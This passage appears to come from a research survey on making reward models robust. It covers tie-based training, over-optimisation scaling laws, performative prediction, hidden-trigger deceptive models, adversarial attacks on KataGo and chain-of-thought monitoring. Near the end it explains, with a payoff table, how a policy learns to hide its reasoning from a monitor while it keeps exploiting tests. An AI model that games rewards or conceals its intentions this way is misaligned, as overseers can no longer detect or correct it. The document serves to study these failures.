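−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 0.69. If a reward model gives an extra point for every 100 words, a 300-word answer and a 100-word answer differ by 2 points, and the loss is 1.13. Training on such ties reduces the reward for length even though nobody has named length as a problem.

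This lesson might not carry over completely to relevant answers, because a reward model could learn to score all irrelevant answers the same and still favour longer relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties in which a language model rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one but keeps its style. These ties gave the best results on reWordBench, which alters answers in 23 ways that preserve their meaning, while the ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Every kind of tie worked better than using no ties.

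Before training, Crome discards the generated pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently. So it also uses a reward model's failures, but only those that appear among the pairs the language model wrote.

The main test compared three versions of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters:

| RewardBench accuracy | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
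|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |

On reWordBench, Crome did better than the other two on 21 of the 23 changes. However, its accuracy still fell 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, while RRM's fell 21.5%. The pairs raised overall accuracy much more than they reduced the damage from irrelevant changes.

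Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of several answers from a language model. With 32 answers per question, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with the rest tied. Crome's advantage grew with the number of answers, which suggests that it better handles the rare flaws in larger samples. But this is a milder test than the policy training in the Adv-RM experiments, because the language model was not trained on the scores.

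### Attributes that nobody listed

Crome gets its list of qualities from a language model, which was Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced it with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, overall accuracy on RewardBench fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, which was still above RRM. The method therefore doesn't depend on one model, though a better list or better rewriting seems to help.

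The list does not need to include spurious features, because the ties can cover them. Srivastava and colleagues support this with a theorem about an idealised reward model with yes-or-no attributes. The error grows with the number of genuine qualities but only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so about twice as many examples are enough to compensate for going from 100 to 10,000 spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a genuine quality never changes a spurious feature. Real answers often break this assumption, since adding a missing fact usually makes an answer longer. To offset this, Crome also uses its rewritten pairs as ties under unrelated questions.

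Omitting a genuine quality from the list is a bigger problem. Crome then generates no pairs that isolate that quality, so the reward model can learn about it only from the original preferences. The ties may even teach the model to ignore it. Suppose that one of two answers contains dangerous medical advice, and Crome attaches both to a question about gardening. Neither answers the question, so Crome labels them a tie even though one is dangerous. Crome's higher safety score suggests that this was not a general problem in the experiment, but it could still affect qualities that the benchmark doesn't measure.

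Even a listed quality may get the wrong label. Comparing two answers that differ only in their citations shows whether the citations help only if someone judges which answer is better. Crome instead takes the label from the instruction to improve or worsen the answer. If the language model wrongly assumes that more citations always make an answer better, every pair about citations will repeat the mistake.

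### Separating features inside the reward model

Two methods from 2026 try to avoid such lists. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which changes the structure of the reward model. The underlying language model represents a prompt and its answer as a long series of numbers. CausalRM splits this representation into a part meant to hold the causes of the reward and a part meant to hold everything else, such as length and style. It calculates the score from the causal part alone.

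Several other terms in the training loss shape the split between the causal and non-causal parts. A second predictor learns to predict the annotators' preference from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the representation to make this predictor fail. Another term limits how much information the causal part can carry. The two parts together must also reconstruct the original representation, so that the model doesn't discard information.

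CausalRM judged 85.6% of pairs correctly on five sets of mathematics problems from outside the training data, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary reward model. It judged 62.3% correctly on four dialogue sets from outside the training data, compared with 60.7% for the best alternative.

It is less clear why a feature would end up in the right part. If length predicts the annotators' choices, the second predictor can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. But training also favors keeping length in the causal part, because length helps predict preferences. A single set of preferences isn't enough to distinguish predictive features that are causes from those that merely occur alongside them.

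In one experiment, Yang and colleagues tested this directly by adding a fixed opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. A rule that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, is right 80% of the time on such data. In the test, the phrase was equally common in good and bad answers. The table shows accuracy on test sets like the training data.

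| Reward model | Trained without the phrase | Trained with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

CausalRM lost very little accuracy. InfoRM, an earlier method that also limits the information in its representation but does not split it, lost less accuracy than the ordinary model. This suggests that the limit provides much of the protection and that the split adds to it.

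InfoRM's results also show that one robustness test may reveal little about another. On mathematics, training a policy against InfoRM reduced the share of correct final answers from 66.9% to 48.0%, while its predicted reward diverged from the real results. With CausalRM the share rose to 74.0%. The phrase test used dialogue and a different base model, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the phrase test alone would have given a developer little reason to expect InfoRM to fail so badly on mathematics.

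*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an answer reflects the intent of its prompt. Its method, CARP, trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. Each prompt in the decoder's training data has four answers from different sources. The features the answers share should reflect the prompt, while differences in style should average out. The reconstruction error, s, is low if the answer matches the prompt and high if it drifts off topic.

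For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, CARP trains the reward model with the loss

−log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) + k(s₁ − s₂)),

where k sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the preferences imply a gap of 2 points between the scores, and k(s₁ − s₂) is −1 because the preferred answer matches the prompt better. The reward model then has to produce a gap of 3 to reach the same loss. In effect, the new score is the ordinary score minus k times the reconstruction error.

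The decoder told the original answer apart from a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but it identified the preferred answer over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. The error therefore carries little information about which answer people prefer, and Lu and colleagues use it only to supplement human preferences.

On RewardBench, CARP raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. With a 2-billion-parameter model, CARP reached 74.5% and RRM 75.5%. These scores are not directly comparable with Crome's because the two experiments used different preference data. In a separate test that used the same answer at two lengths, CARP scored 48.0%, close to the 50% that a model ignoring length would score, while the ordinary reward model scored 24.6%.

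CARP does not need a list of qualities, but it gives special treatment to one, which is staying on topic. This causes trouble when the best answer departs from what the prompt asks for, as a refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic. The smaller model's safety score fell from 83.2% to 79.1%, even though Lu and colleagues had switched off the correction for the most extreme training pairs to reduce this problem. The reconstruction error also does not help detect answers that are on topic but false.

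### Invariance penalties for reward models

Yang and colleagues say that two earlier works, Ovinnikov et al. (2024) and *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add an explicit invariance term to reward model training. *Beyond Reward Hacking* uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions, to limit the influence of features such as length or flattery. Developers have to name these features beforehand, so this approach also depends on a list, in this case of features that should not affect the reward.

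The main comparisons for Crome, CausalRM and CARP include neither V-REx nor IRM, so they do not show whether equalising risks would help a reward model. In principle V-REx is easy to apply. The environments could be groups of annotators or types of prompt, and the risk would be the average preference loss in each.

However, REx's difficulty with unequal noise would apply here too. If careful annotators choose the better answer 95% of the time and careless ones 75%, separate models fitted perfectly to each group would still have average losses of 0.20 for the careful group and 0.56 for the careless one. A strong variance penalty could then worsen predictions for the careful group.

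Generated pairs could supply some of the variation that V-REx needs. If longer answers usually win in the human data, developers could create a second environment by using a language model to add errors to the longer answers. A reward model that relies on length would then have very different risks in the two environments. But generated labels may also be more consistent than human ones, which would make the risks differ for reasons unrelated to length.

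## What changes when an optimiser chooses the new situation?

A chance shift, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, may make a proxy more or less accurate. Training a policy to maximise the proxy instead steers it towards outputs that the proxy scores too highly, and these can come to dominate what the policy produces even if they were rare at first.

Suppose all of a language model's answers are equally good, and a reward model scores 98% of them correctly, overrates 1% by 3 points and underrates 1% by 3 points, so its average error is zero. With a penalty of strength β = 0.5, the exp(R/β) formula from the first section multiplies the probability of each overrated answer, relative to a correctly scored one, by 403. The overrated answers then make up 80% of the policy's output, the underrated ones almost vanish, and the average error rises to 2.4 points.

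Each correction to the scores also changes where the next policy goes. The repeated game over known environments leaves this out because its adversary can only reweight environments the developer already has.

### Finding a rare exploit

An exploit is a kind of output that the proxy scores far too high. If it makes up a share p of outputs, the chance that n independent outputs include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

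| Search | Rate of the exploit | Outputs | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| Random tests | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 95% |
| Optimiser | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Above 99.99% |
| Red team, looking in the right place | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Above 99.99% |
| Red team, looking in the wrong place | 1 in 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

A developer who runs 10,000 tests will therefore probably miss an exploit that a search over a million outputs will almost certainly include. The developer also has to recognise the failure, while an optimiser only has to detect a high score. If reviewers notice only half of the exploits they see, the developer's chance of finding one falls from 9.5% to 4.9%.

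The formula assumes that each output is a fresh draw with the same chance of containing the exploit. Suppose the exploit appears in 1 in 1,000 outputs for 1% of prompt types and never for the rest. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000, but a developer who runs all 10,000 tests on one randomly chosen type has only a 1% chance of finding it. An optimiser's outputs are also not independent, because training makes an exploit more common after the policy receives a high score for it. If each update doubled its rate, the exploit would rise from 1 in 100,000 outputs to about two thirds of outputs in 16 updates.

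A red team is a group of people or models that deliberately looks for failures. In the table, directing the search makes one exploit a hundred times as common, so 10,000 directed tests are about as likely to find it as a million undirected ones. Adv-RM directed its search by training a policy to produce answers on which two reward models disagree. But directing a search towards one kind of exploit can make another kind rarer, and the last row shows how easily the red team would then miss it.

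Directed searches can also estimate how common a failure is. If a search makes every instance of an exploit exactly 100 times as likely, each one it finds counts as 1/100 of one found by ordinary sampling. Ten exploits in 10,000 directed outputs then imply an ordinary rate of 1 in 100,000. This is called importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies it for outputs too rare to find by random sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it by altering a model's internal activations so that harmful outputs become more common. For failures with a probability of around 1 in 10,000, this needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

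Such an estimate applies to the distribution of inputs and outputs that the developer specified. Wu and Hilton point out that a shift in the distribution can make rare failures much more likely, and training a policy against the proxy causes such a shift.

### The laws of over-optimisation

Researchers had often seen policies get worse while their proxy scores rose, but collecting enough human preferences to measure the effect was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised language models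 from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

The experiments used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For both, the distance d from the original policy is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula for the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

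The gold reward, measured from a starting value of zero, followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly over-optimisation sets in. Both depend on the proxy and the method. This β is not the penalty strength used earlier. The next table shows the best-of-n formula with made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

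| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

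Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold reward at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

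Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to the forms of Goodhart's law. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the gold reward half as much as the proxy, but never lowers the gold reward. This regressional form can therefore explain why the gold reward initially rises less than the proxy. They attribute the later fall in the gold reward mainly to the extremal form, as when a policy writes answers longer than any in the proxy's training data.

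They did not expect their experiments to show the adversarial form, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warn that the formulas may fail for models that can do so.

### What later studies confirm and revise

The formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

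Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The expected gain is at most

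σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The K in the formula explains the initial rise that Gao and colleagues measured. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and the divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to log n when n is large. The data impose a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the best a policy can do is pick the best of the roughly 2pM compared answers that suit the prompt.

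This limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1%, it is 3.9 standard deviations for 100,000 comparisons and 4.9 for 10 million. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the allowed divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

To test the law, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √(log M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward, while a straight line in M explained about half. For the smallest proxy, they could not tell from the data whether √(log M) or log M fit better. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. They leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

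Their theory describes the highest achievable gain and doesn't explain the fall after the peak. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising it further can't reduce the expected gain. A real reward model can make systematic errors that optimisation then exploits.

How a policy's size affects over-optimisation remains uncertain. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimised to almost the same degree. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this result rests on only two sizes and that other evidence is mixed. Under direct alignment, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. In other settings, more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. More capable evaluators may not prevent over-optimisation.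 According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason more before scoring are not necessarily more robust to it.

A limit on KL divergence can also fail if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose an exploit makes up one in a million of the original model's answers, and the policy raises this to one in a thousand. The KL divergence is only about 0.006. If the proxy overrates the exploit by 10 points, the average proxy score rises by about 0.01, but if the error is a million points, the average rises by about 1,000. The other 99.9% of answers are no better than before. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough to offset their size. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light-tailed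 errors, so this mechanism may not explain the falls that Gao and colleagues saw, but future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a more general and more worrying conclusion. It establishes conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results, much as the curves of Gao and colleagues peak at an intermediate amount of optimisation. The argument assumes a fixed objective, whereas developers can retrain a reward model as the policy changes.

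Gao and colleagues calculate what retraining might achieve. They divide the total distance d into k equal steps and assume that developers fit a new reward model before each step, that α and β stay the same, and that the distances add up. Under reinforcement learning, this raises the final gold reward by

βd · log k.

Each doubling of the number of reward models adds 0.69βd, so going from four to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. The formula must fail for large k, since the gain can't grow forever. It also assumes that each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first one was near the original policy.

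### When the data respond to the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives a more general account of retraining when the deployed model influences the data. For example, if a lender predicts that a group of borrowers will often default, it charges them more interest, and the higher payments cause more defaults. The lender then retrains its model on these defaults.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data produced by deploying a model with parameters θ. Repeated risk minimisation deploys the current model, collects data from D(θ) and fits the next model to that data. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

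Suppose the default rate, in percent, is 1 + e × the predicted rate, and each new model predicts the last observed rate. The update is then

next = 1 + e × current.

| Strength of response (e) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | Approaches 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.125 | Diverges |

With e = 0.5, each round halves the distance to the stable point at 2. With e = 1.5, the formula also has a fixed point, at −2, but each round increases the distance from it by half. Retraining converges in this example only if e lies between −1 and 1.

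The general theorem guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is strongly convex, its gradient changes smoothly with the model and the data, and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. How small this last change must be depends on the shape of the loss. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can diverge if any one of these assumptions is dropped.

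Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when each model also trains on data from earlier rounds. Suppose that drivers avoid roads with a forecast of heavy traffic, with e = −1.5 and traffic measured relative to its usual level. Retraining on only the latest round's data gives forecasts of 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, and the swings keep growing. If each model instead trains on equal amounts of data from the last two rounds, the forecasts settle at 0.4. The same change doesn't stop the divergence at e = 1.5, where every round pushes the rate in the same direction.

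Even when retraining converges, the stable point may not serve the target. In the lending example with e = 0.5, the stable model's predicted default rate of 2% is exactly right, but only 1% of borrowers would have defaulted if the lender had acted as though the rate were zero. The stable model is accurate partly because it causes the defaults it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats closeness to the best model as a separate question from convergence, but it defines "best" as having the lowest prediction error on the data that the model itself causes, which is a different goal from reducing defaults.

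This applies to reward models by analogy, with the reward model as the predictor and the answers of a policy trained against it as the data. But these answers can change abruptly when the reward model changes slightly. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and a small correction to the reward model moves the first answer from 0.1 points above the second to 0.1 points below it. With a penalty strength of 0.01, the policy's probability of giving the first answer drops from above 99.99% to below 0.01%. With a strength of 1, it drops only from 52% to 48%. A stronger penalty makes the policy respond less to changes in the reward model, which convergence requires, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

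The theorem's other assumptions are also doubtful here, since a neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. But no result of this kind shows that alternating between a reward model and a policy will converge.

A stable reward model could also be wrong about answers that the policy no longer gives. Suppose short answers are better, but the reward model underrates them, so the policy always writes long ones. New preference data then compare only long answers, and the reward model can fit those data perfectly while still underrating short answers.

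### Rewarding real improvement

Strategic classification studies people who change their features to get a better decision from a classifier. Many papers treat all such changes as gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement, which also changes the quality that the classifier is meant to measure. For example, a student can raise a test score by learning the material, which is improvement, or by obtaining the answers in advance, which is gaming.

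"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. In the earlier citation example, preference data could not show whether citations improve answers or skilled writers just use more of them. Rewarding citations improves answers in the first case but only adds citations in the second. A procedure that always chose the right incentive would therefore have to determine which explanation is true.

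The effort each change takes also matters. Suppose a writer has one spare hour. Checking facts would raise both an answer's quality and its score by 2 points, while padding would raise only the score, by 3. To get the higher score, the writer pads the answer. If the developer reduces the weight on length until padding adds only 1 point, the writer checks facts instead. The lower weight may predict quality less accurately in the original data, where length was a useful sign of quality, but it gives the writer a better incentive. Earlier work on preventing gaming relied on a suitable cost function, and Miller and colleagues show that designing one also requires causal inference.

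*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) divides features into those that cause the outcome, those that are only correlated with it and those that are unobserved. Its learning method has to account for how people change their features in response to the classifier and how those changes affect the outcome. A reward model likewise has to account for how the policy changes both the features and the outcome. A reward model that used no features the policy could change would not be exploitable, but it would also provide no training signal for improving the policy.

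### Situations that designers can describe but not build

All the methods for finding failures discussed so far need a concrete example to train on, but some failures may have triggers that nobody can produce in advance. Paul Christiano gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but an adversary would have to find them first. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A developer can write "2032" in a prompt, but the model might look for evidence that is harder to fake.

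Random tests offer limited reassurance about such failures. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably in all n training steps and will take m steps after deployment. If every step has the same independent chance of failure, and all values of this chance were equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one failure after deployment is m/(m + n + 1). After a million training steps without a failure, this is about 1% for 10,000 further steps and 50% for another million. The assumption that every step has the same chance of failure does not hold for a model that can recognise deployment.

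Christiano proposes relaxing the adversary's task, an idea that Hubinger develops. The adversary only has to describe a class of situations, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing one. This description is called a pseudo-input. An overseer judges how the model would behave in such situations, and training penalises the model if that behaviour would be unacceptable. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, but behaviour such as deception may not.

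Christiano sets two requirements for pseudo-inputs. A model must be able to avoid unacceptable behaviour on all of them without too much difficulty, and an adversary must be able to find a bad one easily if any exist. The first rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass that test. Hubinger's version allows very general descriptions but weights each by its probability. The penalty for a description is

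P(the description is true in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, if it is true).

Suppose the overseer thinks that an input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the factors, and that the model would misbehave on such an input with 90% probability. The penalty for this description is then 0.00009. If half of all inputs are routine questions, and the model misbehaves on one in a million of these, the penalty for a description of routine questions is 0.0000005. The adversary therefore chooses the description about the factors, even though nobody can write a matching input.

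This moves the difficulty from building examples to judging them. The overseer has to know roughly which situations will arise after deployment. It also has to predict the model's behaviour in situations it can't sample, so it can't just run the model and watch. Hubinger therefore considers transparency, the ability to understand a model's internal workings, the central problem. The overseer would need to know more about the model than the model itself does. A safe model must also be transparent enough for the overseer to verify its safety, and it's unclear whether such a model could compete with less transparent ones.

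The overseer in this scheme is an amplified version of the model in training, such as the model working with people. If the model is already untrustworthy, its overseer may be too. Hubinger suggests using an older version that developers still trust, and returning to an earlier stage of training if that version finds a problem. This works only if the older version can still understand the newer one.

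The Alignment Research Center has since recast the overseer's judgement as an estimation problem. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents methods for estimating the probability of a catastrophic output without running the network on concrete inputs. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan to train a model until this estimate is acceptably small.

The estimate would then be a proxy too. Training could lower it by making the model safer, or by finding a model whose danger the estimator misses. The plan therefore calls for an estimator robust to adversarial pressure. The language models in the experiments Hilton presented had only one to four layers.

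## Do repeated attack and retraining keep pace?

Developers can retrain a system on a failure they find, and an optimiser can then search for another. The clearest record of many such rounds comes from the board game Go. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers repeatedly attacked and repaired KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program of the time.

### The contest over KataGo

KataGo learns by playing against itself. It chooses each move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. The December 2023 version needs only 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

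Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the network but not read its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then to surround and capture the whole ring. This "cyclic attack" won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when it used ten million. The adversary is otherwise weak and loses to amateurs, who can stop the attack just by capturing the small group of stones inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

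Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions typical of the attack. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but an adversary that resumed training against the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary used a different attack, inducing KataGo to give away two stones for nothing and then relying on the rule against repeating a position to stop it from recapturing. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. Another cyclic adversary then won 75% of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits.

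For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved defender. The defenders quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary they had trained on, but the last adversary still beat the last defender 42% of the time at 65,536 visits. A newly trained adversary that had not trained against any of the earlier defenders won 81% of games at 512 visits.

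The third defence used a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network evaluates the board by combining local patterns, so it might misjudge a ring that spans much of the board, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games. Even the original adversary, which had never played a program of this type, won 2.5% of its games.

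| Defence | KataGo-style defender's visits | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Added positions, December 2023 (two-stone trick) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 (cyclic attack) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
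| Nine rounds, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the computation used to train any earlier adversary from which the new one started. The transformer's figure is so high because the transformer itself had little training. Adapting the old adversary to it took about 410 days of computation on one graphics processor (GPU-days), compared with 563 to train the transformer.

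The other percentages understate how much compute the attack took relative to the defensive work, because they count all of KataGo's ordinary training as the defender's compute. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days to the 21,700 already used to train the program. The fresh adversary took 1,400 GPU-days, which is 5% of the total but about a fifth of what the nine rounds used.

The nine rounds provided some protection. The fresh adversary's win rate fell to 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits instead of 512. But the defended network was weaker in ordinary games, losing 66% of the time to the undefended 2022 network with equal search.

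Each defender could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds but remained vulnerable to new versions of the same attack. Most of the reliable new attacks again used a ring, with a different shape, size or group of stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but the networks apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general principle.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original adversary, it reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. It was also stronger in ordinary play, winning 60.9% of games against four KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for a purely convolutional network. The drop in successful attacks suggests that architecture contributes to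 the problem. But 24 recorded games are a fixed test, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack. Measuring how much harder the new network is to exploit would require training an adversary against it.

### What carries over to reward models

Go should be a favourable case for the defender. Its exact rules leave no dispute about who won, and each turn allows a limited number of moves. KataGo also plays far better than any human on average. Its failures therefore show that a system can perform excellently on average and still be beaten reliably with little effort.

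A reward model lacks several of these advantages. KataGo can learn from a lost game without anyone labelling the moves, but when a policy finds a strange answer with a high score, a person or another model has to judge whether the answer is bad, and may be wrong. The range of possible texts is also far wider than the range of legal moves. KataGo can search for longer when a position is difficult, whereas a standard reward model scores an answer in one pass.

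Other differences favour the reward model. The Go adversary gained only when KataGo lost, so all its training went into finding weaknesses, but a policy can also raise its score by giving better answers, so some of its training will go into that. The developer also decides how long the policy trains and can replace the reward model along the way, while the KataGo networks stayed frozen as the adversaries learned. The win rates in Go therefore can't serve as estimates of how often a policy will defeat a reward model. They are better evidence that a system's success against known attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against an adversary that can adapt.

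### Retraining the evaluator alongside the policy

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes several ways to keep an evaluator up to date. Developers can collect new preferences about the current policy's answers, let one model both write and judge answers, or train the reward model and the policy against each other.

The cited experiments have mixed results. Wolf and colleagues found that repeatedly refreshing the reward model can reduce over-optimisation, but only with certain choices about how to update it and which data to carry over. The URPO method trains the policy and the evaluator in a single step. When it relied entirely on rewards the model generated itself, it often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, so it still needed human preference data.

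According to the survey, the evaluator and the policy may adapt to each other until they settle on a hidden form of exploitation. The survey's best evidence comes from Baker and colleagues, who monitored the written reasoning of models learning to program. A monitor that read the reasoning caught more exploits than one that was given only the actions. But when the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, models could learn to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and continue exploiting the tests.

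To see why a penalty can have this effect, suppose an honest solution earns 1 point, an exploit earns 3, and the monitor subtracts 5 points whenever it detects an exploit.

| Behaviour | Reward without monitor | Chance of detection | Average reward with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Exploit with open reasoning | 3 | 90% | −1.5 |
| Exploit with concealed reasoning | 3 | 10% | 2.5 |

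The policy's best response is to conceal its reasoning. If it switches completely from open to concealed exploits, the monitor's detections fall from 90% of tasks to 10%. This looks like a large improvement, but the policy still exploits every task. A penalty above 20 points would make honesty the better choice, but only if further training didn't push the chance of detection below 10%.

This supports the warning for systems that train directly on a monitor's verdicts, but it doesn't show that every jointly trained evaluator and policy will end up this way. Developers can also keep a second monitor out of training and compare the two. If the first monitor's detections fall but the second's don't, the policy has probably learned to evade the first.

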